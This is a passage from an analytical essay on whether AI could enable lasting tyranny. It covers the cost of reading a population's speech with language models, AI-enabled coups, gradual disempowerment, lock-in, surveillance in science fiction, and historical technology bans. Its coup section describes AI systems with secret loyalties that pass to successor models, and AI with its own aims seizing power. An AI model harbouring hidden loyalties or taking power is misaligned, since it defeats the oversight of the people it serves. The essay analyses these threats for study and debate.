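In 2002 the difficulty was that nobody could read what the machines collected. Stross compared it to drinking from a firehose. Language models can now do the reading, and their prices are public. In late November 2026 Google Cloud charged $0.15 per million tokens to read text with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models, for customers willing to wait for the results. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) To estimate what it would cost to read everything that 1.4 billion people say, assume that:

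- each person speaks 16,000 words a day;
- a word takes one and a third tokens, which is about right for English;
- the state already has the words as text;
- the model writes a daily report of 200 tokens on each person, at $1.25 per million tokens.

Each person then produces about 21,300 tokens a day, and the whole population about 30 trillion. Reading them costs $4.5 million a day, or $1.6 billion a year, and the reports add about $130 million. The total is roughly $1.26 per person per year, or about 1.5% of the officers' assumed wages. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, sells a small model that reads a million tokens for $0.14, so the result doesn't depend on one company's prices.

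Turning speech into text costs more than reading the text. If the model listens to recordings instead, Google Cloud counts 25 tokens for each second of sound. A person who speaks 150 words a minute needs about 107 minutes to say 16,000 words, which raises the yearly bill for the country to about $12 billion. Processing all sixteen waking hours would cost about $110 billion, nearly as much as the officers, so it would make sense to cut out the silences. Microphones, networks and storage cost extra, although most people already carry a microphone they bought themselves. Bostrom estimated that his "freedom tags" would cost $140 per person per year, and reading the transcripts would cost about 1% of that, so the cost of monitoring what people say, which once made total surveillance impossible, has almost disappeared.

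The reports would contain many mistakes. Suppose one person in 100,000 is plotting against the state in a country of 1.4 billion, and the system flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 13,860 of the 14,000 plotters and about 1.4 million innocent people, who would make up about 99% of its suspects. Stross expected errors of this kind. He imagined someone looking up books on living with AIDS for a sister's friend, and a health insurer drawing the wrong conclusion from the browsing record.

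A tyrant could arrest people on such evidence, though a decent government could not. An obedient citizen would face only a 0.1% risk of arrest, compared with 99% for a plotter, so people would still have an incentive to obey.

Tyrants have more to fear from a lack of honest information. Caplan points out that in a totalitarian state, warning of a looming disaster comes close to dissent, so people keep quiet. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Listening to everyone's private conversations would not solve this problem, because once people know that a machine is listening, they will say what is safe even at home. The more thoroughly the ruler listens, the less he learns about what they think. The problem is smaller for things that instruments can measure directly, such as the amount of grain in a store. A badly informed regime also isn't necessarily weak. Stalin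 got his atomic bomb very quickly by making it the economy's top priority.

Caplan also doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin's death, the Soviet state kept a whole nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, which did not require watching everyone. The danger to the system came from sceptics inside the party. East Germany's collapse supports his view, since the regime fell when the Stasi was near its largest. Better surveillance would let a ruler intrude further into private life, but on this evidence it would not by itself keep him in office.

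### Laws that nobody meant to enforce fully

Stross took the word "panopticon" from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which jailers in a central tower could see every inmate without being seen. He used "panopticon singularity" to mean the point at which processes outside human control determine how people behave. For example, many people in Britain smoked cannabis when he wrote, even though it was illegal, but doing so would be impossible after a panopticon singularity.

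Much of his essay is about law. Legislators don't expect the police to catch everyone who breaks a law, he argued, and they often pass laws to reassure voters or frighten criminals. They leave unpopular laws in place because a vocal minority supports them, or because ignoring them is easier than repealing them. By his figures, about 30% of the British population had smoked cannabis, an offence that carried up to six months in prison, and Massachusetts still had a three-month sentence for sex outside marriage. Almost everyone has broken a speed limit or misstated a fact on an official form, so almost everyone would be convicted if machines detected every offence.

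Perfect detection would make existing laws harsher without any new legislation. If the police catch one speeding driver in a hundred and fine him £100, speeding costs £1 a time on average. If they catch every speeding driver, it costs £100. Where lawmakers set a penalty high because offenders usually escape, the same penalty would be far harsher if every offender were caught.

The law review essay *Imagining Perfect Surveillance* describes an imaginary device called the Watcher, which instantly and without error reports who committed almost any crime. Voters would probably demand gentler laws once the police started arresting their children, and in a democracy they might get them, but the essay questions whether such a device would improve the law. It also suggests that legislators might take over the discretion that prosecutors now have.

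A tyrant has no reason to repeal laws, because he can detect every breach and punish only the people who annoy him. In *The Logic of Surveillance*, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier quotes with interest an essay arguing that stored records raise the chance of finding some crime that any given person has committed. This selective enforcement differs from what Stross feared, a tireless enforcer that can't overlook an offence. Such an enforcer would also arrest the ruler's friends and generals. Most rulers would want exceptions, and someone would have to decide who gets them, which brings back the favouritism and corruption of older police states.

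### Soldiers and officials who may refuse

Even a ruler with complete information needs people to make arrests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this restrains governments. A government can't antagonise its police and army too much, or the part of the population they come from, because they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Officers can also refuse particular orders. Citizens can revolt as a last resort. AI could weaken all of these checks by replacing the officers and by predicting unrest early enough to stop it. Elites also have other reasons to want as few enforcers as possible, according to the essay that Schneier quotes, which describes enforcers as an insular class that looks after itself and costs money that elites would rather spend on other things.

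Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this to the seizure of power. Tom Davidson and his co-authors, who work on the long-term effects of AI, start from the fact that anyone who stages a coup today needs many people to help or at least not to interfere. They see three routes around this:

1. The head of a government, army or company replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally and will follow him when he breaks the law.
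2. Developers give AI systems secret loyalties, and other people then put those systems to work, perhaps in the armed forces, without knowing whom they serve. If AI helps to design its own successors, the loyalties could pass from one generation to the next.
3. A few people have exclusive access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuading or breaking into computers.

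A plot gets safer as it needs fewer accomplices. Suppose a coup needs 500 officers, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or warning someone. The chance that all of them go along is under 1%. If the coup needs only ten people, the chance is about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real officers influence one another.

Replacing the other 490 officers with copies of one AI system changes the calculation again, because the copies don't make independent choices, and if one would refuse an unlawful order, they probably all would. An AI reliably trained not to help with coups might therefore be a stronger safeguard than an army of wavering conscripts, but an AI with a hidden loyalty wouldn't protect against a coup by those it was loyal to. So Davidson and his co-authors want developers to forbid their systems to assist in coups and to let outsiders audit them for secret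 loyalties.

A plotter also has to keep the AI obedient. A comment under *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for AI systems with their own aims to take power. The plotter has to trust the AI with seizing power, and can't easily have human staff supervise it because the plan was to do without them. Vinge's view that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool implies the same risk.

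The risk that his own machines would depose him ought to discourage an intelligent usurper, but his people would not regain their freedom if it happened. The risk also does not apply to every machine, since a system may be able to patrol a street or guard a ministry in place of a soldier without being able to replace the ruler. A human tyrant could use such systems without that risk for as long as AI stays at that stage, which might be brief or last decades.

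### Rulers who no longer need their citizens

Vinge expected rulers to grant at least an illusion of freedom because their economies depend on happy, creative people. Kulveit and colleagues broaden that argument and ask what happens when the dependence ends. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan who invested in education and the rule of law helped to bring about democracy within two generations. Elections are the visible way citizens control the state, but the state's need for its citizens may matter more, and people overlook that need because they have never seen a state without it.

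If AI does most of the work, governments will get most of their revenue from AI companies' profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can give less attention to their people. Labour has received about 60% of American output for over a century. If harsh repression made workers a quarter less productive and had no effect on machines, it would shrink the economy a ruler taxes by 15% when labour produces 60% of output, but by only 1.5% when labour produces 6%. A ruler whose character hadn't changed would therefore lose a tenth as much from repression.

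In this account, nobody has to plan a tyranny. In the milder form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, crime falls, public services improve and elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Citizens find the government harder to understand, and their protests have less effect. In the extreme form, the state pursues its own survival and treats people as a nuisance. Citizens live under tyranny if they can no longer check or remove the people or systems that govern them. Vinge's word "pervert" fits this account less well, because the politicians would have lost control too.

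The oil states are weaker evidence than some writers suppose. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend much of their oil money on salaries and services for their citizens. Their rulers don't need taxes from citizens but still spend money to keep them content, although they don't let citizens vote them out. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that a country's institutions at that point matter a great deal.

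That would support the paper's main recommendation, to pass the tax before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens. But a government that taxes AI comes to depend on AI for its income, so the tax would protect citizens only if a later government couldn't keep the proceeds.

A more basic difficulty with the argument is that dependence on workers has never guaranteed that rulers would treat them well. Caplan notes that slave labour was important to both the Soviet and Nazi economies, and that Communist regimes made it hard for peasants to move to the cities. Rulers can get work done by rewarding people or forcing them. Rewards work better for jobs that need initiative, but force works tolerably well for work such as mining. So the loss of dependence would matter most in countries now governed by consent. It would free prisoners in labour camps from forced work, but would also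 remove their rulers' reason to feed them.

How far such a process could go is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. But the AI industry needs courts that enforce contracts, a working electricity grid and foreign suppliers. If the decline of human institutions damaged these, AI progress might stall before the state could do without its people.

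### The death of the ruler

Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and neither faced a serious internal threat. Hitler fell only because he lost a war. Caplan concludes that totalitarian regimes ended sooner than they had to, and that their weak point was succession. Nikita Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. Mikhail Gorbachev, whom the party chose in 1985 when it was running out of reliable veterans, began moderate reforms that he could not control. In China, Deng Xiaoping won a short power struggle after Mao's death, effectively privatised farming, and turned a totalitarian state into an authoritarian one. In each case the state could have continued the old policies, but the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to them.

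Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism* came out of a book club on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where one contributor suggested why dictators' successors tend to be milder. A rising dictator eliminates everyone nearly as ruthless as he is, and once in power he watches for others like himself, so nobody like him is left when he dies. The ruling family of North Korea may have avoided this, because a father can raise a brutal son without fearing him as a rival. Another participant doubted that inheritance selects for effective brutality.

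Caplan lists several technologies that could solve the ruler's problem. Brain scans might expose secret sceptics before they rose in the party. Genetic tests might exclude people disposed to think critically, and a more ambitious regime could breed loyal citizens and raise them in state orphanages. Drugs might make people docile without making them less productive. Better medicine might also keep the leader alive, and Caplan thinks that with good enough medicine Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power. He allows that a regime with a docile population might kill far fewer people, since it would face less resistance.

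AI might make a successor unnecessary. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution faithful to a fixed set of goals for millions of years or longer. Their word for such an outcome is lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that it could last for centuries at the least. The argument has three steps:

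1. Computers can store a very detailed record of what somebody wants, perhaps in the form of an AI that can say what he would have decided. With many copies and routine error correction, the record need never decay.
2. AI systems can run the institution and check one another against the record, replacing any that have drifted from it.
3. If the institution has overwhelming force, nobody outside it can remove it.

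The second step lets a regime last longer than any human dynasty has. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year lasts a century on average, longer than the Soviet Union did, but its chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it must cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,400. A regime that has to hand power to a new person every few decades is unlikely to keep the risk that low.

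Even people who take lock-in seriously admit that the case for it is thin. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, calls his own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, published on Cold Takes. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, thought that most historians and political scientists would find the idea "really out there".

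The argument also holds only if the obedience problem stays solved forever. A ruler who can still revise the record can cause drift himself, since people mellow and change their minds. If he gives up that power, he has to trust the machines to apply his wishes to situations he never imagined, and any mistake in the original record will last as long as the institution does. The first two steps would also be of little use to a state that a stronger neighbour could invade.

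### Freer countries

Caplan thinks other countries are the main reason new leaders so often softened totalitarian rule. People in freer countries were visibly richer and happier, and the party elite saw this when they travelled. A regime can shield its future leaders from foreign ideas by cutting off contact, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But totalitarian states are bad at inventing things, so an isolated one falls behind, perhaps so far that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

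The dilemma disappears if no free country exists. A totalitarian world government could stagnate in safety, and a world divided among a few totalitarian states, like the three in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as stable. Caplan therefore considers world government the most dangerous political development. He warns that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could lead to world government, whereas Bostrom argues for a global authority.

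He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries didn't decrease, and rose to 25% if only one country remained. With cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, his estimate was 3% if parents remained free to use it and 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

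He calls these figures guesses, but they show that his estimate depends far more on the number of countries, which changes it by a factor of 250, than on control of genetic screening, which changes it by a factor of about three. They also imply that he gave a single world state at most about a one-in-five chance, because a higher chance multiplied by 25% would exceed his overall figure of 5%. He repeated the 5% figure in a post on Econlib later in 2008 and said he lost no sleep over it.

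Caplan wrote before anyone had built a capable language model, and AI could weaken his argument. He mentions a 2006 paper in which Bostrom suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan found this highly implausible because modern communications would stop the leader from keeping a monopoly for long enough. That is reasonable for an invention that others can copy from a description. It is less convincing if the lead depends on enormous data centres, or if AI speeds up its owner's research so much that rivals fall further behind even as they copy.

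He also assumed that a closed society must fall behind. If AI can do the inventing, a closed state might keep up without allowing anyone to think freely, and its leaders would have less reason to envy their neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues add that competition also pushes free countries to replace human officials and soldiers with AI, since a state that insists on keeping them may lose ground to one that doesn't. There could then still be many rival states, but they would be more alike.

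### Technology in the hands of dissidents

Orwell's telescreen worked only for the Party, but real technology has helped both governments and their opponents. Caplan acknowledges critics who say that Orwell got the effect of technology backwards. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise resistance. Caplan accepts this about the past but thinks future technology will probably, in the end, provide what totalitarianism needs to be stable.

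He would not try to stop it. He writes that in a decentralised world it is extremely difficult to prevent the development of any technology that people want to buy, which is close to Vinge's view. He recommends letting individuals use new technologies freely and heavily scrutinising governments that use them. Parents who could choose their children's genes would want many different things, he argues, whereas a government might want only conformity.

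Whether AI will help dissidents as the photocopier did depends partly on where it runs. A chatbot in a licensed data centre can report its users, and a government can order the owner to switch it off. A model on a laptop is closer to the photocopier, which worked for whoever had one. Dissidents would therefore benefit if AI needed less computing power, a change that would also defeat a ban on AI. The concentration of computing power that makes a ban enforceable would hurt them. Even if dissidents had laptop models, the state would keep an advantage, because it could run millions of copies and could still imprison people.

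## What science fiction has contributed to the question

Vinge said that a government could use technology to create a new level of tyranny, and his example was his own novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), set about 8,000 years from now. An author who wants readers to believe in a tyranny has to work out how it runs, and readers can then ask what it depends on. A novel can't show that such a tyranny will happen, though, because its author decides the plot.

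### Obedient specialists

In the novel, two human fleets reach a planet whose inhabitants, the Spiders, have roughly the technology of Earth in the early twentieth century. One fleet belongs to the Qeng Ho, a culture of traders, and the other to the Emergents, whose civilisation has recently recovered from a dark age. The Emergents infect the traders with a virus at a reception and then ambush them. The battle cripples both fleets, so the survivors have to live together in orbit for decades under Emergent rule.

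That rule depends on Focus, a mental state induced with a virus called mindrot. The virus began as a plague on the Emergents' home world, and they learned to control it. Technicians use a device like an MRI scanner to make the virus release toxins in chosen parts of the brain. The victim becomes obsessed with one speciality, such as translation, and does brilliant work at it without wanting anything else.

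Vinge had imagined similar minds six years earlier, in his 1993 essay. He suggested that minds of about human ability might still be useful in a world of superhuman machines, and that some of them might have a one-sided "dedication" that would put them in a mental hospital today. Focus turns people into such minds. The novelist Jo Walton points out in *A Finite Future* (Walton, 2011) that the Spiders mistake the Focused for rebelling AIs.

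A line from the novel in Goodreads' *A Deepness in the Sky Quotes* explains why a tyrant would want Focus: "Technical people don't make good slaves." Their work fails without their wholehearted cooperation. Vinge relied on the same limit in 2007, when he argued that rulers have to satisfy the creative people who run a modern economy. The labour camps Caplan describes could force prisoners to mine coal but would have had more trouble making them write good software. With Focus, force works on programmers too, so the rulers no longer need to offer even an illusion of freedom.

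The story depends on someone being able to remove a person's will and leave their expertise intact. That may be impossible in a human brain, since much skilled work consists of noticing when a task makes no sense. Vinge partly acknowledges the difficulty. Unfocused managers have to direct the specialists and technicians have to keep adjusting them, so the Emergent rulers still need some people they can trust. A capable AI that did only what its owner asked would serve a tyrant much as the Focused serve the Emergents, without anyone having to damage a brain.

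The novel contains little about rival states, which Caplan thought the most important check on totalitarian rule. Walton compares the setting to a desert island. The closest thing to a freer neighbour is the conquered traders' black market, which gradually "corrupts" the Emergents by showing them what trade can do.

Pham Nuwen, a legendary trader living among the prisoners under a false name, plots to overthrow the Emergents but comes to admire their technology. He has always wanted an interstellar empire that could end the cycle of civilisations rising and collapsing, and Focus seems to make it possible. He gives up Focus after an ally confronts him and he understands what it does to its victims. His change of heart is a satisfying resolution for a novel, but a would-be emperor's conscience is a weak safeguard against tyranny.

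### The backdoor in the dust

In *A Deepness in the Sky*, the Emergents also watch their prisoners through localizers the size of dust. *Early work towards Vingean localizers* (Finney, 2002) describes localizers as small self-powered devices that sense their surroundings, link up with any others nearby and send the results to a computer. In *Sensor Network Technology in Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky*, the computer scientist John Regehr recalls that the American military research agency DARPA was funding early work on a real counterpart, "smart dust", in 2000. Of the sensor researchers he had asked, only Kris Pister, one of the originators of smart dust, had read the book.

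The localizers belong to the traders. Leitl (2002), summarising the plot in a reply to Finney, writes that Pham makes the Emergents dependent on the devices and then exploits a backdoor he installed when he commissioned them. The tyrants have therefore covered their habitat with sensors that their enemy controls.

For this to work, the rulers must be unable to inspect what they install. In Vinge's story they can't, because the traders' software has been accumulating for thousands of years and nobody knows everything it can do. Specialists called programmer-archaeologists dig through it for useful pieces. Davidson and his co-authors worry about the same weakness in AI systems with secret loyalties, though in their scenarios it helps the usurper. A state that built its own sensors, or had reliable AI to check the code, would be much harder to fool.

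### Ubiquitous law enforcement

In a passage reproduced by Quotewise, Pham learns that a government has "opted for ubiquitous law enforcement", making every embedded computer, "down to a child's rattle", an instrument of the state. He responds that the rulers now "have to run everything". He finds the idea terribly seductive to authoritarians, but thinks no despot has the resources to plan every detail of a society's behaviour. In his experience, the practice has a worse reputation for ending civilisations than planet-wrecking bombs.

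Vinge doesn't spell out the steps in between, but they are easy to infer. People normally get around a bad rule by breaking it. A driver speeds to reach a hospital, or an engineer skips an inspection to keep the power on. If devices prevent every breach, the state has to make a new decision for each situation that the rule's author failed to foresee. A complicated society produces far more of these situations than any office can handle, so work stops and shortages spread. Vinge worries that a society without any disobedience would stop functioning, whereas Stross, in his essay on surveillance, feared that machines would punish nearly everyone under existing laws.

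This makes ubiquitous law enforcement look self-defeating, but only if the state can't plan well enough. In the novel it can't, because Vinge's galaxy is divided into zones with different physical laws, and the story takes place in the Slow Zone, where neither AI nor any superhuman mind can exist. The characters don't know why AI and other great hopes never worked, and they call them the Failed Dreams. A real government might have AI that could grant exceptions as fast as people needed them, and the collapse Vinge describes might then never come.

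Governments have nothing to do with the absence of a singularity in *A Deepness in the Sky*. Walton explains that Vinge believed in the singularity and had to find ways around it to write about recognisable people in spaceships. She calls the idea "completely kooky" but thinks the constraint led him to one of the coolest universes ever. Vinge told *Prometheus* in 1999 that if no singularity came, people in about seventy years might look back on the technological hopes of the 1990s as failed dreams.

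Free societies also collapse in this universe. In the same interview, Vinge described one with thousands of years of history to learn from and hundreds of millions of citizens who understood free trade. They kept making their economy more efficient until a small breakdown could do great damage, while interest groups won special rules for themselves. He credited the point about interest groups to an economist whose name he couldn't remember, almost certainly Mancur Olson. Pham's fleet arrives and perhaps saves a few billion lives. But Vinge drew the "very discouraging conclusion" that if Pham had restored everything perfectly, he would have put the society back on course for the same disaster.

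The economist Robin Hanson (1999) was puzzled that people in the novel never use more than a small part of any solar system's resources. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that Vinge's central assumption was that no form of social organisation could stay stable in the Slow Zone. If Dai is right, the novel offers no support for permanent tyranny, even though the Emergents control their subjects more deeply than any real tyrant has. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reach the opposite conclusion about lock-in because they assume the kind of AI that Vinge had ruled out.

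### Telescreens and glass walls

Earlier writers had to imagine tyrannies in which people did the watching. *Surveillance in Speculative Fiction* (Clarke, 2009) compares the two best-known examples. In Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, from the early 1920s, Guardians listen through membranes mounted along the streets. George Orwell wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in 1948, after television had arrived, and his Party watches through two-way telescreens on the wall.

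Orwell's central character, Winston Smith, can't tell whether anyone is watching at a given moment, so he has to behave as if someone always is. This saves a great deal of labour, but apparently not enough for the Party to watch everyone. The Party mostly leaves the "proles", about 85% of the population, to themselves, and few of them have telescreens. It concentrates on its own members, who are best placed to threaten it. Machines can now read transcripts so cheaply that cost no longer gives a tyrant any reason to leave the other 85% alone.

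Orwell says much less about the people watching through the telescreens, who would have to stay loyal while learning everyone's secrets. He also makes his three superstates too evenly matched to conquer one another, so the Party does not face competition that might make stagnation dangerous.

The state in Zamyatin's *We* does more than watch its citizens. At the end of the novel, it orders an operation that destroys the part of the brain responsible for imagination. The narrator, a former rebel, then betrays his friends without distress. The operation makes citizens safe to govern but presumably useless as inventors, so a state that relied on it would have trouble keeping up with a rival. Focus removes that disadvantage, which makes the Emergents a more worrying invention than Zamyatin's surgeons, even though Vinge's story ends more happily.

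Clarke concluded in 2009 that few of the surveillance devices in science fiction remained to be invented. Writers have been less accurate about who would control these devices, or at least have made incompatible guesses. In cyberpunk, the style that William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made famous in 1984, corporations hold the power and the state hardly matters. Surveillance is everywhere, but people find ways to avoid it.

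### Bans on technology

Vinge had written about blocking technology long before he told Godwin how hard it would be. In *The Peace War* (1984), administrators at an American weapons laboratory take control of the bobbler, a device that can enclose anything in an impenetrable sphere. They call themselves the Peace Authority and use the bobbler against the world's armies and occasionally whole cities. To protect their monopoly, they outlaw technological progress and return most of the world to something like the nineteenth century.

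The ban holds for half a century, long enough to count as blocking a technology, and the Authority enforces it by overt force, without blowing up the world. Vinge had therefore imagined an exception to his later claim: a government could block progress if it alone had a weapon that disarmed everyone else and left the planet usable. Nobody has such a weapon. Nuclear weapons come closest in power, but several states own them, and using them would destroy much of what the attacker hoped to rule.

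The Authority loses because its prohibition also holds back its own research. Its bobbler is the size of a house and needs enormous amounts of power. The Authority doesn't understand that the spheres it makes stop time inside and burst after about fifty years, releasing soldiers everyone had thought dead. Rebels called Tinkers have secretly developed better electronics, and one of the bobbler's original inventors works out how to build a smaller version, which they use against the Authority's power supply. A ban on AI could fail in the same way if the necessary computing power kept falling and only the people evading the ban were working on new methods. An Authority with a competent secret laboratory might have lasted much longer.

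Vinge told *Reason* that the singularity is present in *The Peace War*, "but far offstage". In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people come out of bobbles to find that the rest of humanity has vanished, possibly into a singularity. In Vinge's fictional history, then, the Authority only postponed the singularity.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) depicts a more successful ban. Thousands of years before the story begins, people rose up against thinking machines and destroyed them, and their descendants treat building another as a religious crime. Vinge cited the novel in his 1993 essay when he argued that competition would defeat such laws.

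Herbert partly answers this by having his empire train people called Mentats to do the work of computers, so a ruler who obeys the ban gives up less. In the earlier game between two states, a smaller advantage from cheating makes it easier for both sides to keep abstaining. The ban also rests on a taboo that everyone shares, but Herbert doesn't explain how the taboo reached every planet, or why no ambitious noble built a machine in secret and won, which is the case Vinge was asking about.

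The reason for the revolt in *Dune* also bears on Vinge's other claim, because the ban was a response to a perverted technology. According to one of Herbert's characters, people had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this let other people with machines enslave them. The ban did not produce a free society, since the empire that keeps it is feudal and brutal.

In Charles Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), a state called the New Republic limits most technology to the level of late nineteenth-century Europe, partly to guarantee everyone a place in society. The winners of a civil war destroyed its last cornucopia machine, a device that can make almost anything. Then the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, arrives at one of the Republic's colonies and drops telephones from orbit. Anyone who tells the Festival something it hasn't heard before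 can have whatever they wish for. A revolutionary trades a political tract for a cornucopia machine, and within days the colony's economy and government are falling apart. Like the governor, the revolutionaries fail to govern the colony, because people who can make anything don't want a new government either.

Stross gets this result by having the abundance come from an outside donor too powerful to fight and too indifferent to bribe. If the New Republic had owned the machines, it could have rationed them. After the Festival leaves, some colonists choose to live under imperial officers again, and the government on the home planet survives. The story is a good argument that a ban can't survive contact with people who never agreed to it, but a poor guide to what happens when the government gets the technology first.

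In the same novel, a superhuman intelligence called the Eschaton successfully bans humanity from sending anything back in time, because time travel could undo its own existence. It enforces the ban by destroying offenders' worlds. Forethought's paper *A nightwatchman on every probe* has since made a case for a less violent version of this idea, superintelligent surveillance of space settlements, on the grounds that punishment after the event would be useless if a single rogue star system could destroy everything. By contrast, one of Stross's human characters says people on Earth learned to live with some harm from dangerous technology because total surveillance and censorship would have been worse.

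### Abolishing the people

In 2007, Vinge half remembered a headline from a story, "Today Parliament Met and Abolished the People". Reason magazine printed his question about who wrote the story but gave no answer, and the story remains unidentified.

Bertolt Brecht made a similar joke in "The Solution", his poem about the East German workers' uprising of June 1953. An official of the writers' union hands out leaflets saying that the people have forfeited the government's confidence, and Brecht asks whether it wouldn't be simpler for the government to dissolve the people and elect another. The joke works because a government can't do this. East Germany's rulers needed their workers, and in 1961 they built a wall to keep them from leaving.

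Brecht's poem is funny because it describes something impossible, but it would be possible for the governments in Eric Drexler's remark, which no longer need citizens. Vinge quoted the remark in 1993 while discussing the physical extinction of humanity, so he evidently had something worse than neglect in mind. Kulveit and colleagues later developed the same idea into an argument about taxes and labour, which is easier to test than Drexler's version. Drexler's remark also leaves out a step, because a ruler who doesn't need his citizens has one less reason to treat them well but would still need a reason to get rid of them.

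### Whether stories count as evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this way of thinking in a 2007 essay, "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence". He observed that people who discuss AI often begin with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though the films were past cases to learn from. To tell a story, even a careful science fiction writer has to choose one outcome and fill in the details, whereas a forecaster can say that something is uncertain. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. If a plot needs ten independent things to happen and each has an 80% chance, the whole plot has a chance of about 11%.

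Yudkowsky also argues that a story can mislead people who don't believe it. Those who start from a film's scenario adjust it slightly and never consider the many possibilities that nobody has filmed.

The needs of a plot can distort how fiction portrays surveillance. According to Clarke's survey, writers have paid much less attention to the collection and matching of personal records than to cameras. He suggests that this is because data flows are hard to make exciting. Someone who learned about surveillance from novels would therefore look for telescreens and might overlook databases.

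An author can make any political system work in a story, and Vinge was open about favoring his own views. At the end of *The Peace War*, a sympathetic air force officer hopes to restore a government like that of the twentieth-century United States, an ending that annoyed his libertarian readers. In *Vinge explains The Peace War ending* (Vinge, 1987), he said that he had wanted to present the arguments for her view and then "step on them" in a later story, which he admitted might be too polemical. He also told Prometheus that an anarchist society in one of his early stories stayed stable only because it had umpires who broke up any group that grew too powerful, "and that was magic".

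Science fiction writers can't control what audiences learn from their stories. In *science fiction and freedom*, Brin (2016) reports that a Chinese blogger said the democratic parliament in the *Star Wars* films looked chaotic while the dictator's empire looked stable, and that this was worth thinking about.

Defenders of science fiction usually claim that it helps people think about change, which is a more modest claim than that it predicts the future. In an introduction to an anthology of war stories for the Atlantic Council (2015), General Martin Dempsey quoted the novelist Samuel Delany's view that imagined worlds train people to think about real changes. Vinge told Godwin that science fiction might do for humanity what dreaming does for a sleeper. Dreams "are mostly nonsense", he said, but sometimes people wake up and realise that they have underestimated a possibility or a threat.

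Yudkowsky could accept most of this. A dream contains no new information about the world, so it can't justify a higher probability. It can expose an unexamined belief, such as the belief that skilled workers need freedom to work well, but the evidence for that belief has to come from elsewhere. In the interview, Vinge said that his novel "showed how" a government could create a new kind of tyranny, but the novel only shows how one might work if someone found a virus that nobody has yet found.

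## Past attempts by states to stop or destroy a technology

Governments have often tried to stop technologies, and their record is a better test of Vinge's first claim than any novel. Hardly any blocked a technology completely, but some attempts lasted a long time. The attempts differ widely in how they worked and why they ended.

### Guns in Japan and ships in China

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon copied them, and by the end of the century warlords were sending thousands of gunners into battle. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that Japan then went back to the sword. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, gathered the gunsmiths into one town, let them sell only with official permission, and ordered fewer guns each decade. The samurai supported this because they disliked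 a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman. The policy lasted until American warships arrived in 1853, and Perrin offered it as a hopeful precedent for the nuclear age.

Historians of Japan have disputed most of this. Although Japan stopped improving its guns, the regional lords kept their arsenals and samurai went on studying gunnery. The historian David Howell has described widespread gun ownership among farmers, who used guns to drive boar and deer away from their crops.

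Peace is a simpler explanation than the shoguns' policy. After they put down a rebellion in 1638, the shoguns fought no major war for two centuries and faced no foreign threat, so they had little reason to keep their weapons up to date. Within about fifteen years of the arrival of foreign warships, both the shogun and his domestic enemies were buying modern rifles.

In China, Admiral Zheng He led seven enormous naval expeditions for the Ming emperors between 1405 and 1433, reaching India, Arabia and East Africa. A new emperor suspended the voyages in 1424, his successor allowed one more, and then they stopped for good. Officials thought the voyages wasted money that the court needed for defence against the Mongols, and they distrusted the palace eunuchs who ran them.

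The court could end the voyages by not paying for them, because nobody else in China would have sent such fleets. Its ban on private overseas trade was much less effective. Smugglers ignored it, and in 1567 the government legalised much of the trade. By then Portuguese ships had been visiting the Chinese coast for half a century. This fits Vinge's argument that a country which gives up a technology leaves it to others, although the Portuguese first arrived about eighty years after the voyages ended.

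### A pause that ended on purpose, and a control that leaked

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique for splicing genes from one organism into another. They worried that bacteria with new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance might escape. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The following February, about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments.

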